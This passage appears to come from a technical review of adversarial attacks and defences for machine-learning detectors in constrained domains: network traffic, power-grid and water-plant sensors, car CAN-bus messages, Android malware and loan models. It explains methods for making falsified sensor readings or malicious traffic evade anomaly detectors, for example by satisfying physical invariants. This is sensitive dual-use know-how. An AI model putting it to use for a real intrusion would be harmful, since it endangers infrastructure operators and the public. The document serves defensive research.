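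Budgets for network traffic can mislead in the same way. Zhang's team examined budgets of up to 4% of each column's range. If the longest flow in the data lasted two minutes, the attacker could stretch a flow by at most 4.8 seconds, even though a real attacker could add a minute. But the same budget might allow the removal of packets that the attack needs.

Feature-space results can understate the threat as well as overstate it. They overstate it when incomplete rules allow records that nobody could produce to count as successful attacks, and understate it when tight budgets and short searches leave out objects that an attacker could easily build. A single study can make both errors, as Zhang's may have, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A success rate on flow records could therefore be well above or well below what the same attacker would achieve with packets, and only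 an experiment with packets can show which.

An attack on a digital image is complete once it succeeds on the vector, because the altered vector is the image. With a network flow or an app, the attacker must still turn the altered vector into a working flow or app, and this step can fail. That gives the defender a real advantage, but the Android attack and the timing attacks suggest that it is often modest when attackers design for the object itself from the start.

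### Detectors in use

All four network studies attacked models that the researchers had trained themselves on public data, not detectors that an organisation relies on. Real attackers face obstacles that such experiments leave out. Ennaji and colleagues noted in 2025 that even companies that buy intrusion detectors often don't know how they work inside, so an outsider is unlikely to have the inside knowledge that a white-box attack needs. Apruzzese and colleagues, in their 2022 work on realistic attacks, concluded that attackers rarely have access to the feature vector.

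An attacker can try to learn about the model by querying it, but the queries may give him away. The query-based attack in the phantom-state study needed only 10 queries for one type of attack but 328,870 for another. A defender who keeps logs would have a good chance of noticing the larger number.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a 2022 position paper by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, uses three case studies from industry to argue that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. Pierazzi, who co-wrote the paper, had built such attacks himself. The low accuracy of some detectors makes the argument plausible. Sec-SVM missed 31% of malware that nobody had altered to fool it, so an attacker who can try several programs has little need to compute gradients.

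A scarcity of reported optimised attacks on deployed detectors would be harder to interpret. A successful evasion sets off no alarm, so the defender learns of it only if something else reveals the intrusion. Even then, an investigator has the traffic or the program but usually not the method behind it. Padding chosen by an algorithm looks the same as padding a person found by trial and error. Companies also have reasons not to publish their detectors' failures.

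A gradual decline in detection is no easier to interpret. Malware changes all the time, often for reasons unrelated to machine learning, and detectors get worse as it does. To keep this from distorting their results, Pierazzi and colleagues randomly mixed apps from the whole period in their training and test data. A company can't train its detector on future malware, so if the detector misses more than it did last year, the company may never find out whether anyone was trying to evade it.

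Scarce reports are still somewhat informative when investigators have looked closely at known evasions and keep finding simple tricks. That suggests simple tricks are enough against current detectors, and a company would do well to address them first. It doesn't suggest that the same detectors would withstand a more sophisticated attack, because attackers have little reason to attempt one while simple tricks work.

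## Industrial and vehicle systems bound by physical laws

To fool a network detector, an attacker has to send packets from which the detector will compute the numbers the attacker wants. A sensor in a water plant or a power grid reports its numbers directly, so an attacker who has taken it over can make it report anything. Physical laws govern the water and the current but not the readings, so they limit the attack only if something compares the readings with each other.

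*ConAML* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes a gateway that checks incoming measurements against rules written by engineers and removes any that break the rules before they reach a model. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) calls such rules physical invariants, meaning relations among sensors and actuators (pumps, valves and other devices that act on the process) that hold during normal operation. Some invariants follow from conservation laws, and others come from the control logic, such as a rule that the inlet valve closes when the tank is full.

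### A tank with three sensors

Suppose a tank with a floor area of two square metres has a meter on its inlet, a meter on its outlet and a level sensor. If 5 litres a second flow in and 3 flow out, the tank gains 200 litres in 100 seconds and the level rises by 10 cm. An attacker who wants to flood the tank raises the inflow to 9 litres a second, and the level rises by 30 cm in the same time. The table shows the readings the attacker could send to hide the change.

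| Sensors he controls | Reported inflow | Reported outflow | Reported rise | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 3 | 30 cm | Consistent, but the operator sees the tank filling |
| Level | 9 | 3 | 10 cm | 20 cm missing |
| Level and inlet | 5 | 3 | 10 cm | Consistent |

An attacker who raised the amount of a loan could also correct the instalment, because he filled in the whole form. With the tank, he may need to correct a reading from a device he doesn't control, and if there were another meter further up the pipe, he would have to take over that device too.

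Real checks must also allow for measurement error. If this check tolerates a discrepancy of 1 cm every 100 seconds, an attacker who controls only the level sensor can understate the rise by that much each time, leaving the reported level 36 cm too low after an hour. A check that added up the flows over the whole hour would detect the discrepancy, although small errors in the meters would add up too.

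### How many meters are enough

Li and colleagues describe three limits on the attacker. He can't see the model or the readings of sensors he hasn't compromised, the readings he falsifies have to satisfy physical laws, and he has to finish before the sensors send their next readings.

Their attack handles laws that are linear. Where one wire splits into two, for example, the current in the first must equal the sum of the currents in the other two. If the true readings *m* satisfy a set of such equations, Φm = c, the altered readings m + δ satisfy them exactly when

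Φδ = 0

An attacker who adds 1 to the reading on one branch and 2 to the reading on the other must add 3 to the reading on the main wire. Sums and multiples of valid changes are also valid, so the attacker can proceed in small steps. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient of the model's loss, keeps its values for the sensors that can vary freely, and calculates the others from the equations.

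This is quick, but a step can lower the loss instead of raising it. Suppose the gradient is −4 for the main wire and 1 for each branch. If the attack keeps the two 1s, it has to set the main wire to their sum, 2. The loss then changes in proportion to −4 · 2 + 1 + 1 = −6, so it falls. Projecting the gradient onto the permitted changes would instead give −2, −1 and −1, which raises the loss. Li and colleagues' description of their method as a "best-effort" search seems fair.

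For the sensors he can't read, the attacker substitutes samples from historical data and looks for a change that works with enough of them.

Li and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated power grid with 39 junctions and 46 power-flow readings. Grid operators estimate the state of the network from such readings and discard any that fit the estimate badly. Liu and colleagues showed in 2009 that false readings pass this test if they satisfy certain linear equations, and researchers have since trained neural networks to catch them. Li and colleagues changed the false readings further, subject to the same equations, so that the readings would pass both the old test and the neural network.

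The attacker controlled 10, 13 or 15 of the 46 meters. In the simplified model of the grid, the voltage angles at the junctions determine all the flows. One angle serves as the reference, which leaves 38 free angles, so the 46 flows must satisfy 8 independent equations. An attacker with any 10 meters can therefore change the readings in at least two independent directions while still satisfying the equations, and an attacker with 15 can do so in at least seven. With eight or fewer, there may be no such direction, depending on where the meters are.

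The detector was right 98.3% of the time before the attack. An attacker who knew the model and all 46 readings reduced detection to 0% in all three cases, whether or not the attack obeyed the equations. Obeying them made the injected error smaller, by 38%, 41% and 12% respectively. Li and colleagues consider a smaller error worse for the attacker because it distorts the operator's view of the system less. Attacks that obeyed the equations also took longer, but still less than a tenth of a second.

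This is good evidence that physical laws alone didn't protect this detector. It is weaker evidence about limited access, because the attacker could read every meter, though he could change only some. Li and colleagues also designed versions of the attack for attackers who can't read every meter, and tested a simulated water-treatment system. They conclude that the attacks remain effective under practical constraints.

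### Hiding an attack in progress

An attacker who is already interfering with a plant needs to conceal the effects. Taormina (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied this problem for detectors that learn normal operation and raise an alarm when they reconstruct the current readings poorly. Such a detector can learn relationships between sensors that no engineer specified.

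The obvious way to hide is a replay attack, in which the attacker records readings during normal operation and plays them back later. Taormina found that this increases the number of alarms if the attacker can alter fewer than 95% of the features, because the recorded readings don't match the live ones. In a plant with 51 sensors and actuators, the attacker would need to alter at least 49 to avoid this. Researchers had commonly assumed that replay attacks were very hard to detect.

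That threshold applies to replay, not to concealment in general. Taormina's two new attacks alter only a subset of the sensors and use constraints learned from the system's data to keep the readings consistent. One optimises the false readings against the detector, so the attacker has to know the model. The other needs no access to the detector, and it worked against three types of neural network. Taormina demonstrated the attacks in real time on a physical industrial testbed, which is stronger evidence of a practical threat than the power-grid simulation.

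Learned constraints are only approximate, however. Li and colleagues compared their attack with a 2019 method by Erba and colleagues, which passes altered readings through a network trained to reproduce normal data. They object that this method requires the attacker to read every sensor and that the resulting readings may still violate physical laws. On the power grid, Erba's method also reduced detection to 0%, but the errors it injected were less than half the size of those from Li's attack.

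### Attacking under general constraints

Many laws aren't linear. Nishad and colleagues allow any rule of the form g(x) ≤ b, provided that g is differentiable, so that an attack can calculate how each feature affects it. That includes ratios and products but, as with CARDIFF, excludes lists of permitted values. Their attack, Constrained Adversarial Perturbation (CAP), looks for the smallest change that satisfies every rule and flips the label:

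minimise ½‖δ‖² subject to g(x + δ) ≤ b and y · f(x + δ) < 0

Here f is the model's score, whose sign gives the predicted class, and y is the correct class, either 1 or −1. In the universal version, the attacker looks for one δ that works for many records.

Earlier penalty-based attacks such as CPGD subtract the violations from the loss they try to raise. CAP uses an augmented Lagrangian, a standard optimisation method that adjusts the weight of each rule as the attack proceeds:

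1. Start with no change, a weight λ near zero for each rule and a penalty factor ρ of 1. Treat "the model must give the wrong label" as one more rule.
2. Add up the size of the change, each violation times its weight, and each squared violation times half its penalty factor. Move δ a small step in the direction that reduces this total.
3. Update each weight to max(0, λ + ρv), where v is the amount by which the record breaks the rule, or a negative number if it has room to spare.
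4. From time to time, increase ρ for the rules that are still broken, up to a fixed limit.
5. Repeat, and keep the change with the highest success rate.

If ρ is 1 and a record breaks a rule by 2 and then by 1, the rule's weight rises from about 0 to 2 and then to 3. Once the record satisfies the rule by a margin of 5, the weight drops back to 0 and the attack can concentrate on other rules.

Nishad and colleagues used loan records, general network traffic, packet data from 40 medical devices, and readings from scaled-down versions of a water treatment plant (SWaT) and a water distribution network (WADI). The table gives the percentage of records for which the attack, within an L2 budget of 0.4, satisfied the rules and changed the label.

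| Data | Features | Universal: CAP | Universal: ConAML | Individual: CAP | Individual: MoEvA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 47 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 45.2 | 19.4 |
| Network traffic | 76 | 58.3 | 10.3 | 83.8 | 63.4 |
| Medical devices | 45 | 75.4 | 35.1 | 97.8 | 95.2 |
| SWaT | 51 | 49.6 | 10.7 | 91.2 | 89.0 |
| WADI | 123 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 25.6 | 3.8 |

For the universal attack, the paper reports gains of 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points over the strongest baseline, although its own figures for network traffic give 48.0. When each record gets its own change, the advantage depends on how long MoEvA2, the evolutionary search, may run. With a larger search, MoEvA2 succeeded on 69.4% of loans, compared with 56.6% for CAP, and roughly matched CAP on the other data, but it was much slower.

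The results for the water systems provide little evidence about physical laws, because the researchers didn't use any of the plants' known laws. They calculated one weighted sum of all the columns that stays close to zero in normal operation, and required the altered readings to keep that sum below its average plus one standard deviation. An attacker can satisfy that rule and still report a tank that fills with no inflow. CAP's attacker also knows the model completely and can change every feature, including the actuators.

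The attacks also started from normal readings, so a successful one on the water data causes a false alarm rather than concealing a real attack. False alarms can do harm, for example by leading operators to ignore the detector. But an attacker's success rate at making normal readings look suspicious may differ from the success rate at making suspicious readings look normal. The two rates could differ greatly for WADI, where 99% of the records are normal.

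### Messages inside a car

The electronic units in a car exchange messages over a shared network, the CAN bus, which doesn't encrypt messages and can't verify who sent them. An attacker who controls one unit can read every message and, after silencing another unit, send false ones in its name. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, tested whether such an attacker could also disguise the false messages to evade six neural-network detectors. They used two datasets recorded from real vehicles and added synthetic attacks to one of them.

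Their most effective method adapts DeepFool, an image attack that estimates the distance to the decision boundary and moves the input just past it. It lowered the detection rate for malicious messages by an average of 30.9 percentage points when the attacker knew the detector. The drop was 10.4 points when the attacker had to train a substitute model, whether on the detector's own training data or on data from a separate recording. Some changes made with a substitute model made the attack easier to detect.

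The validity rules required only that each value be a whole number within its range. The reported speed, for instance, had to agree with the engine only to the extent that the detectors had learned to link the two.

Longari and colleagues then examined whether the disguised messages would still have the intended effect. They compared plots of the normal signal, the original attack and the disguised version. Some disguised signals still did what the attacker wanted. Others escaped detection by returning almost to the normal value. For example, if a false speed of 120 km/h becomes 52 in a car travelling at 50, the detector misses it, but the attacker achieves nothing. The detection figures count such cases as successful attacks, so they overstate the threat. It is unclear by how much, because the researchers judged individual plots and had no vehicle on which to test the messages.

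They also tested whether an attacker could act fast enough to use the attack on live traffic. It needs up to 50 rounds of calculation for a sequence of messages, which is too slow for the CAN bus. The attacker could instead prepare a sequence in advance and wait until the preceding messages resemble the ones it was designed to follow. This worked reliably for only 2 of the 12 message types tested, both with slowly changing values. The other ten offered few suitable moments, and successful attempts needed more than 37 matching messages on average, nearly the whole 39-message history that the detectors use. The researchers conclude that advance preparation is "often possible", which seems stronger than these results support. They also left out the most resilient detector, because too few complete sequences had evaded it.

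### Laws, access and time

Physical laws probably protect a model more than format rules do, but only if the attacker can't reach all the sensors that a law connects. If he can, a conservation law is no harder to satisfy than the instalment formula, and he doesn't have to build packets that produce the right numbers. No study here varied the laws, the attacker's access and the available time separately on the same system, so this judgement combines results from quite different experiments.

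The power-grid results come closest to isolating the effect of physical laws, which reduced the size of the false readings but not the attack's success rate. The attacker's access seems to matter more. In the grid, the number of meters the attacker controls determines whether any false readings can satisfy the laws. In the car, denying the attacker access to the model reduced the attack's effect by about two thirds under the same constraints.

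Limited time was a serious obstacle for attackers on the CAN bus but not on Taormina's testbed. A universal change reduces this obstacle because the attacker can prepare it beforehand.

A check on readings can catch only attacks that alter the readings. The phantom-state attack on industrial traffic changed the timing of packets but not their contents, so the tank's inflow, outflow and level would still have agreed. To defend against false readings, an operator can add meters. Each new meter that the attacker can't reach can remove one of the independent ways to alter the readings and still pass the check.

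## Constraints and adversarial training as defences

An operator who adds a meter to a plant creates one more rule that false readings have to satisfy. Defenders in other domains can likewise add rules, or they can reject records that break existing ones. They can also train the model on adversarial examples, as researchers do with images, but must then decide whether those examples need to obey the rules.

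### Rejecting impossible records

A filter in front of the model can discard every record that breaks a known rule. The attacker then has to find a record that obeys the rules and still fools the model, which constrained attacks already do. Counting invalid attempts as failures amounts to assuming such a filter, so studies that do this also show how much a filter would help.

In Simonetto and colleagues' 2021 experiments, plain PGD fooled the loan network on 22.2% of applications, but a filter that rejects rule-breaking inputs would have stopped all of them. The evolutionary search MoEvA2 fooled the same network on 99.9%, and at least 97.5% would have passed the filter. An attack not designed to follow the rules can also satisfy them by chance. One such attack fooled a random forest on 11.3% of phishing pages before the validity check and 8.5% after it.

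A spelling checker does the same job for text. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues ran one on the output of two attacks. It caught 87.4% of the successful examples from DeepWordBug, which changes letters ("poorly" becomes "pKorly"), but only 7.3% of those from TextFooler, which replaces words with near-synonyms ("poorly" becomes "faintly").

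Filters help most where the attacker supplies the numbers directly, for example through a web form or a hijacked sensor. A lender can go further and calculate the instalment itself, so that the applicant cannot enter a false one. A network detector that computes its own flow records gains little from a filter, because no packets can produce an impossible record.

Filters also make mistakes if their rules are wrong. At the 1.7% rate that Sheatsley and colleagues found for genuine records in 2021, a filter on a network with a million flows a day would wrongly reject 17,000 of them.

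### Inventing new rules

Simonetto and colleagues tried to make a domain more constrained than it naturally is. They took pairs of columns that matter most to the model and that the attacker can change, and added a yes-or-no column for each pair:

new column = (x₁ is at least its average) XOR (x₂ is at least its average)

XOR, or "exclusive or", gives 1 if exactly one of the two statements is true and 0 otherwise. Under the new rule, this column must always match its definition.

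Suppose the average loan is $15,000 and the average income is $70,000. An applicant who earns $60,000 and asks for $16,000 is above average in only one column, so the new column holds 1. If an attack lowers the loan amount to $14,000, the new column has to switch to 0 or the record becomes invalid. XOR jumps between 0 and 1, so it has no useful gradient from which an attacker could predict the switch.

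They retrained the models with the extra columns and attacked them with MoEvA2, assuming the attacker knew the new columns and rules. The table gives the attack's success rate in percent, next to the rate after retraining with adversarial examples added.

| Data and model | No defence | New rules | Adversarial retraining | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, neural network | 97 | 80 | 82 | 77 |
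| Botnet, neural network | 100 | 0 | 1 | not tested |
| Loans, random forest | 42 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Botnet, random forest | 5 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| Malware, random forest | 39 | 29 | 38 | 29 |
| Phishing, random forest | 32 | 21 | 22 | 16 |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the new rules work as well as adversarial retraining. This is roughly true for the neural networks, but retraining did much better than the rules on the loan random forest and worse on the malware random forest. The test of retraining was also hard, because the attack had four times the perturbation budget of the examples used in training.

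A more basic problem with calling these columns constraints is that they don't restrict what anyone can submit. The lender's software would calculate them from the application, so they would be correct automatically, and even an applicant who has never heard of them would obey the new rules. Not knowing about them would hurt him only if he planned his changes against a copy of the model that lacks the columns. An attack that edits the finished record without knowing the rules would do far worse, because it would leave the new columns at their old values and a filter would reject many of the results.

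The success rate must therefore have fallen because the model changed, because the search became harder, or because of how the experiment measured distance. The search did become harder. MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations to reach a success rate of 84% against the defended loan networks, compared with 12 against the undefended one. The gradient attack CPGD's success rate dropped from 9.85% to zero. Image researchers call this obfuscated gradients, and Athalye, Carlini and Wagner warned in 2018 that it gives a false sense of security, because an attack that doesn't need those gradients can still succeed.

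The distance measure may explain even more. Switching a yes-or-no column is an L2 change of 1, but the budget for loans was 0.2. If the new columns count towards the budget, as the published formula for distance suggests, the attack could not switch even one. For botnet traffic, the budget was 4. The rule for choosing pairs appears to select 19 columns and combine each with the other 18, so moving one of them across its average would switch 18 new columns, a distance of 4.24, which is over the budget. That alone could account for the drop from 100% to zero, but it would not hold back a real botnet's operator, for whom changes in columns that the detector calculates take no effort.

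The method doesn't depend on the domain having rules, either. A defender could compare pairs of pixels with their averages in the same way, so even if the method helps, it would not make loans or network traffic easier to defend than images.

### Cheap training examples and realistic ones

In principle, adversarial training does not need examples that satisfy the domain's constraints, because a model that resists every change within a budget also resists the valid ones. But training may produce only partial resistance, and a real attack may exceed the budget used in training.

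Adversarial examples that ignore the domain's constraints are much faster to make. For Windows malware, Dyrmishi and colleagues measured about 0.002 seconds per example for PGD, which ignores the constraints, and 45 seconds for AIMED, which rewrites real programs and runs them in an isolated environment to check that they still work. Making 1,500 training examples would therefore take about three seconds with PGD and 19 hours with AIMED.

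The experiment tested whether examples that take little compute to generate are good enough, using the same number of examples for each method. The table shows accuracy in percent under a realistic attack.

| Data | Realistic attack | Ordinary training | Trained on cheap examples | Trained on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
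| News | TextFooler | 16.1 | 17.3 | 26.1 |
| Neris botnet | FENCE | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Rbot botnet | FENCE | 84.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Virut botnet | FENCE | 70.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

The examples that took little compute to generate came from DeepWordBug for text and from PGD for botnet traffic and malware. Training on them helped a little for text, worked perfectly for botnet traffic and did almost nothing for malware. Generating four times as many didn't close the gap for text or malware.

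For botnets, training on PGD examples was arguably the better choice. None of those examples satisfied the known rules of the data, but on Virut, training on them lowered the detector's AUC on unaltered traffic only from 0.80 to 0.79, while training on FENCE examples lowered it to 0.72. The perfect scores are limited evidence of robustness, because the Rbot detector had an AUC of 0.64, not far above random guessing, and FENCE was the only attack tested. A stronger attack might succeed, as CAA did against one adversarially trained botnet model in TabularBench. FENCE also produces valid flow records but no packets, so its botnet examples are "realistic" in a weaker sense than AIMED's working programs.

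The malware results show that valid examples are not always useful for adversarial training. Dyrmishi and colleagues also retrained the malware model on examples from MoEvA2, all of which satisfied the stated rules, but accuracy under AIMED fell slightly, to 75.8%. Retraining on invalid examples had helped on botnet traffic.

To find out what did matter, they compared the examples in three ways:

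- Direction, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two attacks change a record in the same direction and 0 if their changes are at right angles. PGD and FENCE scored between 0.88 and 0.97, and the two text attacks scored about 0.9. PGD and MoEvA2 each scored only 0.39 against AIMED.
- Aggressiveness, meaning how far an attack moves a record, divided by the distance to the nearest genuine record of the class it imitates. AIMED averaged 42 and the cheap malware attacks about 0.02.
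- The columns that change. PGD and FENCE both made their largest change to the bytes sent from port 443, which encrypted web traffic uses. On malware, MoEvA2 changed only columns for byte frequencies, while AIMED also changed hundreds of others, many of them for imported functions.

Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples that take little compute to generate help only if they resemble realistic ones in all three respects. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from three domains that also differ in their models and training methods. The botnet detector was a neural network, trained on newly generated examples throughout. The malware model was a random forest trained with one fixed batch, in which the PGD examples came from a substitute neural network. "Similar" aggressiveness is also a loose standard, because FENCE moved Neris records about four times as far as PGD did.

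The size of the changes may well be the main reason adversarial training failed on malware. Training on tiny changes does little to protect a model against enormous ones, whether or not the tiny changes satisfy the domain's constraints.

### Android detectors

Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found an even larger gap on Android malware. They attacked three detectors: DREBIN, a neural network that uses DREBIN's features, and MaMaDroid, which analyses how parts of an app call one another. They retrained each detector repeatedly on altered versions of 40 malicious apps, then tested it on 100 others.

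Two attacks in feature space generated training examples with little computation. "Salt and pepper" sets random features to their minimum or maximum until the detector fails, and "coordinate greedy" searches for small changes that lower the malware score. The attacks on real apps hid permission requests, encrypted text in the code or moved code around. The table gives the percentage of rewritten apps that each detector caught.

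| Detector and attack on real apps | No retraining | Salt and pepper | Coordinate greedy | The same real attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN, encrypted text | 80 | 85 | 78 | 92 |
| DREBIN, hidden permissions | 42 | 55 | 53 | 88 |
| Neural network, encrypted text | 84 | 83 | 84 | 84 |
| Neural network, hidden permissions | 61 | 62 | 50 | 88 |
| MaMaDroid, code moved at random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 77 |
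| MaMaDroid, code moved using statistics | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 |

With 100 test apps, differences of two or three points mean little, but the gaps for hidden permissions and moved code are too large to be chance. Berger and colleagues attribute them to the features that each attack changes. DREBIN relies heavily on permissions, which the easily made examples seldom alter in the same way. Moving code shifts value from one MaMaDroid feature to another, and neither of the attacks that produced those examples reproduces that pattern. Encrypting text often leaves DREBIN's features unchanged, so there was less to gain from retraining.

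These results are compatible with the success on botnets. PGD and FENCE both follow the gradient of the same model and edit the same flow record, so one can easily substitute for the other. Rewriting an app, by contrast, has side effects on many features, and low-compute methods don't account for which features change together. Berger's low-compute attacks were also weak, since one was random noise and the other looked for small changes. Their failure is good evidence against those two methods but weaker evidence against all training in feature space.

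Retraining a detector on realistic examples of one attack doesn't necessarily protect it against other realistic attacks. Retraining DREBIN on apps with hidden permissions also raised its detection of apps with encrypted text by nine points. But retraining the neural network on apps with encrypted text lowered its detection of apps with hidden permissions by seven points.

### A guarantee for the attacker's columns

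Adversarial training comes with no guarantee, because a better attack may always turn up. Randomized smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for images in 2019, does provide one. The defender adds random noise to an input many times, classifies every noisy copy and takes the majority label. If the most common label has a probability *p* above one half, no L2 change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

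can alter the majority. Here σ is the size of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which grows as *p* approaches 1.

In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) adds noise only to the columns that an attacker sets directly, such as the sizes and header fields of their own packets. The resulting certificate guarantees that no change to those columns within distance R alters the label, provided that all other columns stay the same. Li tested this on Llama 3 and Qwen3, two eight-billion-parameter language models that read flow records as text.

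In the main tests, σ was 0.25 and each record had 200 noisy copies. If all 200 get the same label, *p* is at least 0.966 with 99.9% confidence, so R is 0.456, the largest radius possible with these settings. The median radius reached this limit for three of the four model and dataset combinations involving CICIDS2018 and HIKARI-2021.

To guarantee that an attacker can't succeed by changing each of *k* columns by up to 0.05, the radius has to be at least 0.05 · √k. The last two columns of the table show the percentage of test flows that the model classified correctly with a radius at least that large.

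| Data | Columns the attacker sets | Radius needed | Llama 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CICIDS2018 | 14 of 25 | 0.187 | 69 | 55 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 25 of 82 | 0.250 | 65 | 100 |
| RT-IoT2022 | 27 of 83 | 0.260 | 66 | 65 |

The models first had to be trained on noisy records. RT-IoT2022 required twice as many noisy copies as the other data, and with the standard number the guarantee covered less than 4% of flows. Smoothing lowered accuracy moderately. On CICIDS2018, accuracy fell from about 84% with ordinary training to between 74% and 82% with smoothing, depending on the model and the amount of noise. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because making 200 predictions per flow is too slow for live traffic.

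It is hard to say how large a change in real traffic the radius allows, because Li describes scaling the columns by their standard deviation in one place and by their range in another. The same radius would allow different changes under the two methods.

The bigger limitation is that the guarantee holds only if all other columns stay the same. Li leaves out features that the attacker controls only indirectly, such as flow rates and some timing statistics. But a sender who pads a packet changes the byte count and the bytes per second together. If the model reads both, the altered record falls outside the guarantee, however small the change. The certificate is mathematically sound for the vectors it covers, but these include many that no traffic could produce and leave out much possible traffic.

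Restricting the noise to the attacker's columns didn't clearly make certification easier, either. Li also trained models with noise in every column, then certified them on the attacker's columns or on random sets of the same number of columns. The guarantee covered an average of 70% of flows for the attacker's columns and 72% for the random sets. Choosing the attacker's columns is useful because the guarantee then applies to changes the attacker might make, even if it covers no more flows.

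### Compared with defending images

PGD examples of digital images are already realistic, so a defender can train on them directly. A malware or traffic detector may need to train on adversarial examples built from real programs or packets, which take longer to make and require different tools in each domain. In this respect, constrained domains can be harder to defend than images, especially where attackers rewrite whole objects.

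In a constrained domain, the defender can calculate some columns himself, compare readings from independent sensors and build the model on features that the attacker can't set. An image classifier has no equivalent if the attacker controls every pixel. The last option is probably the most promising, since freezing the columns that a fraudster couldn't influence removed nearly all the successful attacks on IEEE-CIS. It works only if the remaining features are enough to tell the classes apart, and none of these defence experiments tested that.

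None of them defended both an image classifier and a constrained model against comparable attacks either, so the argument that constrained domains are easier to defend is based on the defender's options, not on measured results.
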